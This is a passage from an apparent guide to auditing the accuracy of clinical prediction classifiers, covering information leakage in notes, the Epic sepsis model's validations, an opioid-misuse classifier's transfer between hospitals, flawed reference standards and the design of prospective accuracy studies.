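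Six models that could also request real test results from the record gained 7.2 points on average from reading the summary, but their ranking hardly changed. A hospital comparing products on such a benchmark may therefore still choose the better one but greatly overestimate how often it will be right.

Clinicians choose the tests in a completed record as they work toward a diagnosis. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could solve when it saw all the findings at once. When the model had to request findings step by step, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. In a comparison condition, it first read the whole case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful findings. It was then right in 73.5% of cases with three findings and 77.3% with twelve. The drop from full-information accuracy would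 probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of cases, because Ling kept only those the model solved with all the findings. But the result suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for, which the clinicians behind an archived record have already worked out.

### Plans that clinicians write before the event

Excluding later notes does not remove all of the clinicians' conclusions. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to predict which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. They trained a neural network on notes from before the discharge decision, then used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. They masked the most influential words that also appeared on a list of discharge-related terms, and trained other models on the masked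 notes and structured data such as laboratory values.

Before this masking, their best model had an AUROC of 0.92 and found 82% of next-day discharges. Afterwards its AUROC was 0.91, but that model and two of the other three never predicted a next-day discharge at the usual threshold of 0.5. The researchers emphasise that predictions became more conservative and better calibrated. Their evidence includes a fall in the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

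That comparison is probably misleading. A model that never predicted next-day discharge was right for 96% of patients in the masked results, so only about 4% of them went home the next day, compared with about 22% in the unmasked results. Giving every patient the average risk produces a Brier score of 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78) in the unmasked group and 0.04 (0.04 × 0.96) in the masked group, so the change in the mix of patients could explain much of the improvement.

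The rule for selecting notes is also flawed. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who went home on the sixth day after surgery could therefore have a note from the third day, which proves that the patient did not go home on the first. A fair rule would use the same cutoff time for everyone, such as 8 p.m. on the day of surgery.

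A follow-up by Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, covered 1,956 operations at the same kind of centre, 438 of them followed by next-day discharge. Notes from the day of surgery included phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (the first day after the operation). Masking words in the notes made the model's predictions more conservative. It found fewer of the next-day discharges, and its AUROC did not consistently improve. The researchers acknowledge that a model can infer a masked word from its neighbours. "Likely home", followed by a gap and "if pain controlled", still reads as a plan to discharge. Models that used no notes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95, relying mostly on procedure codes and demographic data. Before trusting that figure, a hospital would need to check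 when staff enter the codes.

Whether a phrase like "anticipate discharge tomorrow" spoils the test depends on who will use the prediction. If the surgeon wrote it at 3 p.m. and the classifier runs at 8 p.m., the classifier can legitimately use it. A prediction that repeats it is useless to the surgeon but could help a bed manager who has no time to read 60 patients' notes. The test is misleading if the team presents the result as a forecast of recovery.

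### The Epic Sepsis Model

The same question arose on a much larger scale with a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of those hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a weighted sum of data in the record, including antibiotic orders, and gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

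In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They calculated an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 stays for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

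In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes part of the difference to how Epic timed the onset of sepsis in its development data. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh described this as a disagreement about definitions and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. But a model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will act, while alerts are most needed for patients whose clinicians have not acted.

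Epic disputed the study in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, when a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic was right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would stay the same. The study did not show how well the model would have done after local tuning.

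The 2021 test counted scores up to when a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but clinicians often suspect sepsis and begin treatment before then. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of excluding scores from after clinicians first suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and gave each stay its highest score within a given period. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate blood test as a sign of suspicion. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

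| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of clinicians' suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Because 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 5% means the flags were about as good as picking patients at random. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only scores after a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they excluded only those after an order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

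Another possible explanation is that the model had less data to work with. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the fall in Epic's AUROC probably reflects how hard sepsis is to detect early, and the rest is consistent with the model picking up doctors' decisions.

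The AUROC of 0.47 may be somewhat too low. A lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of cases, but some doctors order one without having sepsis in mind, so the cut-off may sometimes have come before any real suspicion. Cutting a septic patient's record short also leaves fewer scores to take the highest from. If the records of patients without sepsis covered their whole stay, those patients had more chances of a high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. Even so, 0.87 is not a fair measure of early warning.

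In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had tested the same model in clinical use with different workflows. A spokesperson cited published results in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and antibiotics arrived about 40 minutes sooner. These improvements in care could be real even if the model rarely spots sepsis before clinicians do, since an alert might hurry staff who were already concerned. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Independent studies still generally found low accuracy. TechTarget reported a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, in which the model's average AUROC was 0.65.

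Epic had already begun work on a replacement in February 2021. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company released it in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), using scores the software had produced in live care. Tuttle and colleagues cite the study's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay, which covers scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers excluded scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. The old version, which ran in the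 background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria. The new model therefore passed the check that the old one had failed at Michigan, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

Some features of the study favour the model, though. The study counted patients as septic only if they had received antibiotics and had a culture ordered, so it missed cases that nobody recognised. Because the alerts were live, they could also prompt the orders that made a patient count as septic, but sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests this effect was not large. The researchers also had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The model needs the blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour.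 At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The lower per-prediction AUROC that Tuttle and colleagues found in their silent test is not directly comparable with the results from the four health systems, because they tested the new version without local tuning. The new version's inputs still include medications given and procedures performed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so a hospital has reason to repeat the check on its own patients.

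### An audit a hospital can run on its own archive

The audit team first rebuilds each patient's record as it stood at the prediction time. It keeps only results that the laboratory had released by then and notes that staff had signed, in the version that existed at that time. For a prediction at 9 a.m., the team would exclude the result of a blood sample taken at 8 a.m. but reported at 11 a.m. It must also remove entries without a timestamp, such as discharge codes. The team then runs the classifier on the original and rebuilt records and compares the results. Many archives keep only the final version of a note, and in that case the safest course is to drop any note edited after the prediction time. This may remove more notes for the sickest patients, so the team should count exclusions separately for patients with and without the condition. Filtering by time cannot remove suspicions and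 plans that clinicians wrote down before the prediction time.

Next, the team trains a simple classifier on only the chief complaint, as the triage nurse recorded it. Suppose this baseline has an AUROC of 0.80, while the full classifier has 0.93 on the original notes and 0.84 on the rebuilt ones. Removing later information has then cut the full classifier's lead from 0.13 to 0.04. If the lead is still wide after this removal, the team should look for the reason, which may be legitimate. For example, a patient with known cancer has that history in the notes on arrival, and Zhu and colleagues found some of the largest gains in cancer. The chief complaint can also contain a diagnosis. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 19% of triage complaints included a diagnosis term, as might happen when another doctor has already diagnosed the patient and sent them in.

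The team can then delete terms that name or imply the condition, including abbreviations, synonyms and drugs, from both training and test notes, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls sharply, the classifier depended on those terms, and the team can read a sample of the notes to see whether the terms came from the patient's earlier history or from a conclusion during the current visit. Deleting words is safer than replacing them with a marker. When Zhu and colleagues used a placeholder, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, compared with 49.5% when they deleted the words. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often the author had named a diagnosis.

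Even if a classifier's score holds steady after masking, the notes may still contain information written after the diagnosis. In the MIMIC-IV audit, the same classifier still reached 49.9% after the researchers deleted diagnosis terms and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and past history, compared with 35.8% for the chief complaint. If the classifier is a language model that explains its answers, the team can also search the explanations for evidence from after the prediction time. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) counts such cases and treats the count as a lower bound, since a model can use a later fact without mentioning it.

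For a classifier meant to give early warning, the team also needs to measure accuracy by the number of hours before clinicians recognised the condition. It identifies the first sign of recognition for each patient, such as an order, a referral or a sentence in a note, and finds when the classifier first flagged that patient. An imaginary hospital might see this among 100 patients with sepsis:

| First flag | Patients |
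|---|---|
| More than six hours before the first order | 12 |
| Within the six hours before it | 18 |
| After it | 50 |
| Never | 20 |

The usual archived test would give a sensitivity of 80%, but only 30 patients received a flag before anyone had acted, and only 12 had a lead of more than six hours. The team must count false alarms over comparable periods for patients without the condition, or the sensitivity and false-alarm figures will not be measured on the same basis.

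Orders do not always show when clinicians recognised a condition. If a nurse raised the alarm an hour before anyone typed an order, the classifier gets too much credit. A routine test ordered before anyone suspected the condition can place recognition too early, which makes the classifier look worse than it is. Patients whose condition nobody recognised have no recognition time, although an alert could help them most. The team should report these patients separately, and can identify them only if its labels do not depend on treatment.

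None of these checks can separate an honest history from one that its author shaped after learning the outcome. That requires notes that emergency doctors signed before the diagnosis was known, which many hospitals have but MIMIC-IV does not. A team can run the classifier on both the arrival note and the discharge history of the same patients and measure the difference in scores, though some of it will come from facts that clinicians properly learned later in the stay. For a classifier meant to work on arrival, the score on the arrival notes is the one to use.

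## Checking whose notes are in the archive and how they were labelled

A classifier can pass every check for information added to the records later and still do much worse in live care, because its accuracy on archived records also depends on which patients the test included and who decided which of them had the condition. Before trusting the result, a hospital should compare the test's patients with its own and find out where the labels came from.

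### Clear cases and healthy controls

The easiest way to build a test set is to collect patients with a definite diagnosis, add healthy people, and count how often the classifier tells them apart. Most patients in a clinic fall between these groups, such as a man whose cough could be pneumonia, heart failure or a lingering cold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look more accurate than it will be in practice. The FDA accepts accuracy claims based on archived samples only if the samples represent the intended patients, including the unclear cases.

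Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite an analysis of 184 studies in which those that selected patients and controls separately overstated the diagnostic odds ratio by an estimated factor of about three (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). This ratio is the odds that the test flags someone with the condition, divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81. A third of that is 27, the ratio for a test with about 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition, the share of flagged patients who have it would fall from about a third to about a fifth.

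Poor patient selection does not always make a test look more accurate. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, compared 308 studies of tests for blood-clotting disorders. Among laboratory tests, studies with doubtful patient selection reported specificity 16.3 percentage points higher than the others, but sensitivity 7.6 points lower. No effect remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software that detects dying bone in the hip, found lower accuracy in studies with healthy controls, the reverse of the expected pattern. Eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93%, while four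 with diseased controls had 95% and 96%. Those studies tested different software on different images, so they can't isolate the effect of the controls, but they show that a hospital cannot subtract a standard amount from a published figure.

### Patients missing from the archive

Developers often exclude patients who have few notes. Suppose a classifier detects a disease in 90% of 800 affected patients with full records, but in only 50% of 200 affected patients with few notes, such as people on their first visit. A test on the 800 would report a sensitivity of 90%, but the sensitivity across all 1,000 patients at the hospital would be 82%.

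In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models from late 2025 on the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. They left out simple cases, records without a history or examination, and patients who had not had the essential investigation, such as people with a suspected stroke but no brain scan. These rules may be sensible for comparing models fairly, but in a hospital short of scanners, the patients without a scan may be the ones whose doctors most want help.

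Technical limits removed more patients. Anthropic's Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request and returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of the cases. The researchers scored each model on the cases it answered. The scores hardly changed when they compared all ten models on the 195 cases that every model had answered, so the missing answers had not distorted the comparison much. But a doctor using a Claude model would have received no diagnosis for about a third of patients.

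Pavlou and colleagues recommend an "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an unusable result as a missed case if the patient has the condition and as a false alarm if not. They cite an analysis of heart scans in which this approach gave an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling unreadable scans.

An archive can also leave out whole hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the updated Epic sepsis model's AUROC differed by 0.10 between Michigan and MetroHealth, so a result from only one of them would have been wrong for the other. Software that matches English terms will also miss a history that a nurse recorded in Spanish, and a consultation through an interpreter may leave a shorter note. A hospital can check for such gaps by counting the patients that each exclusion rule would remove from its own records.

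### One classifier at two prevalences

Even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the probability that a flagged patient has the condition changes with prevalence. If a classifier with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity is run on 10,000 patients, that probability depends on how many of them have the condition.

| | A third have the condition | 1.1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 3,333 | 110 |
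| Correct flags | 3,267 | 108 |
| Patients without it | 6,667 | 9,890 |
| False alarms | 133 | 198 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 35% |

A flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the odds start at 1 to 2, a flag raises them to about 25 to 1, but if they start at 1 to 90, it raises them only to about 1 to 2.

The positive predictive value depends on how many cases and controls the team chooses to include. Weighting can correct for this, as it can for net benefit, but *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that predictive values cannot be recovered if the size of the population the patients came from is unknown.

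### An opioid classifier at a second hospital

The two columns of the table closely resemble the history of a real classifier. In *Publicly available machine learning models for identifying opioid misuse*, Sharma, Dligach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to find hospital patients who use heroin or take opioids other than as prescribed. Software first converted each note into codes for medical concepts, so that other hospitals could use the network without receiving any patient's personal details.

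Because opioid misuse is uncommon, the researchers chose 1,000 patients from the 161,520 adult stays at their hospital, Loyola University Medical Center near Chicago, favouring those with opioid-related billing codes or positive urine tests. They also included people with chronic pain or an order for naloxone or a urine drug test, plus controls with none of these. In the final sample, 33.7% misused opioids. On the patients held back for testing, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 91%, and 82% of its flags were correct.

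Afshar, Sharma and colleagues then tested the network at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago (*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, 2021). Nurses there asked patients about drug use on admission, and those who answered positively took a ten-question screening test, which supplied the reference standard. Of 82,881 unplanned adult stays between October 2017 and December 2019, 56,227 had a completed screen, and 628 of these (1.1%) involved opioid misuse. The AUROC was 0.99. At the threshold the researchers judged best, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, but the positive predictive value was only 0.37, with 1,081 false alarms.

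The AUROC probably rose because the patients were easier to tell apart. At Loyola, the network had to distinguish people who misused opioids from many others with chronic pain or a urine test on record. At Rush, most patients had no such history. If a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 patients with chronic pain and none of 900 others, its specificity is 98% across the hospital but 80% in a pain clinic. Oversampling high-risk patients can therefore lower the AUROC and specificity while greatly raising the positive predictive value. If the network had kept its Loyola sensitivity and specificity at Rush, only about 9% of its flags would have been correct.

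In *Machine learning models to detect opioid misuse in Emergency Department patients* (2025), Chhablani, Shahid and colleagues also tested their models on a set of 1,123 visits that they had deliberately enriched with cases of misuse.

The Rush test has its own selection problem, because a third of the stays had no completed screen. Afshar and colleagues found that the unscreened patients were demographically similar to the screened ones. But patients who refused to answer or left early may use drugs more than others of the same age and sex, and the archive cannot show whether they do.

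### What recalibration changed

At Rush, the network's scores were too high at every level of risk, as expected of software trained where one patient in three had the condition. The odds of misuse were about 0.51 in the Loyola sample and 0.011 at Rush. If prevalence were the only difference between the hospitals, dividing each score's odds by 45 would correct for it. A score of 0.5 would then mean a 2% risk, a score of 0.9 a 17% risk, and a score of about 0.98 a 50% risk.

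Afshar and colleagues instead used isotonic regression, which learns the correction from local data. It replaces each score with the rate of misuse observed among patients with similar scores, so the new scores can be used as risks. It keeps patients in the same order, though some may become tied. The positive predictive value rose because the researchers also chose a new threshold, which flagged fewer people.

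| Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, all notes | 0.98 | 0.37 | about 620 | about 1,080 |
| Recalibrated, all notes | 0.81 | 0.72 | about 510 | about 200 |
| Recalibrated, first 24 hours of notes | 0.75 | 0.61 | about 470 | about 300 |

The paper's summary reports a positive predictive value of 0.72 at a sensitivity of 0.81, but its list of thresholds gives 0.70. With either figure, the second version avoids nearly 900 false alarms and misses about 110 more patients. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have achieved much the same. This trade is worthwhile only if a hospital would accept fewer than about eight false alarms to find one more patient. Some hospitals might accept more than eight if an alarm leads to a quiet conversation with an addiction specialist. Others might accept fewer because,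 as the researchers point out, wrongly labelling someone as misusing opioids can be highly stigmatising.

Afshar and colleagues do not describe a separate group of hospital stays for fitting the correction and choosing the threshold, so the recalibrated results may be a little optimistic. A hospital adopting the classifier would need to set both using its own earlier records and test them on later ones.

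The row for the first 24 hours is the most relevant to screening, since the aim is to offer treatment before the patient goes home. The drop from 0.72 to 0.61 is partly because only a quarter of the notes were available. Leakage may also explain some of the drop, because the researchers removed the questionnaire answers from the input but kept consultation notes, which could include an addiction specialist's note after a positive screen.

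### Labels that share the classifier's mistakes

Every figure so far assumes that the reference standard is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the standard identifies 80 of them but also wrongly labels 9 of the other 900 as having it. A perfect classifier would appear to have 90% sensitivity (80 of 89) and a positive predictive value of 80%. Software that copied every mistake in the standard would score 100% on both while missing 20 patients. As Pavlou and colleagues explain, errors in the reference standard lower a test's measured accuracy when they are unrelated to the test's own errors, and raise it when the two tend to be wrong about the same patients.

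Classifiers that work on notes are especially likely to share errors with their labels, because teams often take the labels from the same notes. At Loyola, a trained reviewer read each patient's record to decide whether the patient misused opioids, and the network then processed the notes in that record. If a patient never told a doctor about using heroin, or a doctor wrongly wrote "heroin user", the reviewer and the network would probably make the same mistake.

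Diagnosis codes are an easier source of labels, but Sharma and colleagues note that they miss many cases of opioid misuse. At Rush, codes for drug abuse appeared in 605 of the 628 stays with opioid misuse, but also in 1,190 stays where the screen had found no misuse. Using the codes as labels would have counted all 1,190 of those stays as cases. Some of the codes may refer to other drugs or to past problems, and some patients may have hidden their drug use from the nurse.

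Labels can also depend on what clinicians did, as in the test of the updated Epic model. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* counts a patient as septic only if clinicians ordered blood cultures and gave intravenous antibiotics, and the discharge codes record organ failure. If a classifier correctly flagged a patient whose infection no clinician suspected, the flag would count as a false positive.

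When the comparison method is this fallible, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Both pairs are calculated the same way, but the different names are a reminder that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements raises accuracy

Afshar and colleagues suspected that patients had under-reported drug use to the nurses, so a trained reviewer examined the charts of the 1,091 stays on which the original classifier and the screen disagreed. In 1,081 of these, the classifier had flagged the patient and the screen was negative. The reviewer judged misuse at least probable in 533 of those 1,081 stays (49.3%).

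The reviewer rated 99 of the 533 charts definite, 21 highly probable and 413 probable. The "probable" category included patients with a history of misuse but no current evidence of it, and patients in remission. The nurse had asked about the past year, so someone who stopped using heroin five years ago could truthfully answer no and still count as a probable case. If all 533 were true cases, 68% of the classifier's flags would have been right instead of 37%. If only the 99 definite ones are counted, the figure rises from 37% to about 42%.

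Rechecking only the patients on whom two tests disagree can also make a new test look more accurate than it is. In an FDA example with 220 patients, a new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211. A researcher gives the other nine a definitive test, which matches the new test for eight and the old test for one. After the researcher corrects the labels for those nine, the new test's agreement with the labels rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and its sensitivity seems to be 45/46, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86%, mainly because both tests missed six patients with the condition whom nobody rechecked.

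Rechecking only disagreements can raise measured agreement or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because the agreements are never rechecked. At Rush, settling each of the 1,081 false alarms by coin toss would have converted about 540 of them to agreements, almost the same number as the chart review did. The reviewer's ratings were more informative than coin tosses, since the classifier's average score was 0.96 for charts rated definite and 0.81 for those rated "definitely not". But the ratings and scores could match partly because the reviewer and the classifier relied on the same notes.

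Nobody rechecked the roughly 54,500 stays that both the screen and the classifier marked as free of misuse. If just 1% of them involved hidden misuse, the classifier missed about 545 more cases, and its sensitivity would be about 67% even with all 533 disputed cases counted in its favour. Afshar and colleagues were right not to use the review of disputed cases to revise their accuracy figures. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to test without a perfect standard, also advises against resolving only the disagreements. To estimate accuracy from a second look, a team must also review a sample of the agreements in the same way, using a trustworthy standard.

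### When the label says sepsis began

A label can identify the right patients but give the wrong time of onset. Most research on sepsis uses Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which requires a suspected infection and evidence that organs are failing. Researchers usually calculate the onset time afterwards from orders and test results, so it depends on what the archive holds. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, for example, had to adapt the definition because its data contained no microbiology results. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* describes labelling sepsis after the fact as inherently difficult and hard to replicate.

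In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) compared the Sepsis-3 onset time with clinicians' judgement of when to treat. They showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts based on eight real cases and asked about treatment. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

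This affects what counts as an early warning. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset that labels patients positive from six hours before onset. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would first raise an alert about an hour after the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment. The gap may be smaller on a busy ward, because all eight patients in the survey had sepsis and asking about antibiotics may make clinicians think of infection.

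### Expert panels as the reference standard

Where no single test settles the diagnosis, experts can decide. The FDA accepts a panel's criteria as a reference standard if the panel sets them independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. The choice of standard can change the measured accuracy. Boschetti and colleagues found that in studies using expert judgement as the standard, ultrasound sensitivity was 9.6 points lower than in other studies, and the specificity of scans other than ultrasound was 11.8 points lower.

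In the Johannesburg study, Bassett and colleagues had 539 records and could afford to have a panel of experts judge 300, at roughly $40 per record. Two specialists reviewed each case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, and only afterwards saw the ward's diagnosis and one model's answer. The researchers picked 139 of the cases largely at random, and 161 because the models disagreed strongly with the ward. On a five-point scale, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 3.43 on the random cases and 3.28 on the disputed ones, while the ward scored 2.63 and 2.39. The separate scores show that the models' lead did not depend on the choice of disputed cases.

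Experts also disagree with one another. A second panel rescored 30 of the models' answers, using the first panel's diagnoses as the truth. The two panels' scores for diagnostic accuracy had a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists differ that much when they already have an agreed diagnosis, a difference of a few points between two classifiers may mean little.

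The two most senior panels then re-diagnosed 20 cases in which the models and the first panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels when judged against the senior panels' diagnoses. Bassett and colleagues conclude that comparing models with a single panel can understate their ability in the hardest cases. The result suggests that some of the models' apparent errors were the specialists' errors. But the senior doctors could see the models' answers, which may have swayed them. The selection of cases also had the same flaw as the opioid chart review, because it excluded cases in which the first panel and the models made the same mistake.

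A stronger design would give the senior panel a random selection of cases as well, and hide both earlier answers until it had written down its own diagnosis. The team could then estimate how often the first panel was wrong across all its cases, and recalculate accuracy to account for that error rate.

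## Planning a prospective accuracy study

Checking an archive can show that a published accuracy figure is too high, but rarely what it should have been. To find out, a hospital needs a prospective accuracy study, which tests the classifier on patients as they arrive. The hospital should write the study's rules in a protocol before the first patient enrols, because a team that sets them during the study can unintentionally choose rules that make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

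In the earlier example of an imaginary clinic trying to find undiagnosed diabetes, about 2% of the adults who come for routine appointments have the condition, and the reference standard is an HbA1c blood test.

### Whom to enrol

The protocol sets a start date, after which the clinic enrols every eligible patient in order of arrival until it reaches its target number. If staff enrol patients only when they have time, they will tend to miss those who come on busy mornings, need an interpreter or are too ill to sign a form. The clinic should log every eligible patient and the reason for each exclusion.

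The eligibility rules should admit the same people whose records the classifier would process in ordinary use, and they should rely only on facts that staff know at the prediction time. The same rules apply to software that examines images rather than notes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software that examines digital images of lung tissue. The study admitted only patients with a final diagnosis, which nobody has on the day of a biopsy. It kept 250 biopsy patients and excluded 136 who never received a definite diagnosis, so the biopsy result leaves out about a third of the people the software would face in practice, probably including many of the hardest cases. A safer plan is to enrol everyone, follow unclear cases for a fixed period, and then calculate accuracy twice, first counting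 all unresolved cases as having the condition and then counting none of them as having it.

Consecutive enrolment should also preserve the natural mix of patients. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, exactly 200 patients had invasive adenocarcinoma, in another 150 did, and in a third 300 had no cancer in their lymph nodes. These round numbers suggest that the team stopped adding patients from common groups once they had enough, although they describe the mix as natural.

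### Locking the software and blinding the assessors

The classifier should stay the same from the first patient to the last. For a language model, the protocol has to fix the model version, the prompt, the settings, the code that selects notes, the number of repeat runs and the rule for combining their results. A hospital that uses a model over the internet should ask for a fixed version, because the supplier may otherwise update the model during the study. If the supplier withdraws that version, the team should report results from before and after the switch separately.

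The threshold also needs to be locked before the study begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, tested similar software on breast tissue at three centres. They chose their thresholds on archived cases, then ran the software on 1,558 new patients without retraining it or changing the thresholds. Guo and colleagues locked the software but not the thresholds. They decided in advance that at least 99% of the cases it called malignant had to be malignant, then used the new patients' results to find the lowest threshold that met this target. Their positive predictive values, 100% for biopsies and 99.1% for frozen sections (tissue read quickly during an operation), were therefore certain to meet it, and the thresholds still need to be tested on other patients.

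The people who apply the reference standard must not see the classifier's prediction. Seeing it won't change an HbA1c result from a laboratory machine, but a doctor who knows the classifier flagged a chart may look harder for the condition. Guo and colleagues stored the predictions on a research server that the diagnosing pathologists could not open, and the pathologists finalised every diagnosis before anyone compared the diagnoses with the predictions. The clinic should also take the blood sample soon after the prediction, since a patient tested six months later may have developed diabetes in between.

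### Missing notes, subgroups and registration

Some patients will have no notes, and some classifier runs will fail. If doctors will treat a missing answer as no flag, the team should count it as a missed case in anyone with the condition, as the intention-to-diagnose approach does. For example, if 130 of 140 diabetic patients get an answer and 117 are flagged, sensitivity is 84% (117/140), not 90% (117/130). The protocol should specify how the team will count patients without an answer, how many times it will retry a failed run, and how late a retry can still count. Xu and colleagues excluded cases with failed or badly corrupted scans, but in practice a pathologist would have to read those cases without help.

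The team should name in advance the subgroups it will examine, choosing those where it has reason to expect the classifier to perform worse, such as patients with short notes or those who speak through an interpreter. If a team compares 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even when the classifier works equally well in all of them. The team can still examine other groups afterwards if it labels those results as exploratory.

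Finally, the team registers the study on a public site before enrolment so that readers can compare the plan with the eventual report. This helps only if the entry is specific. Xu and colleagues cite a ClinicalTrials.gov entry for breast biopsies and surgical specimens, and Guo and colleagues cite the same entry for lung frozen sections and a trial with pathologists. An entry that broad may not specify a threshold for each task, and readers would then need the full protocol.

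### How many patients

The size of the study usually depends on sensitivity, because people with the condition are scarce. If the team expects a sensitivity of p and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side, the number of patients with the condition it needs is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

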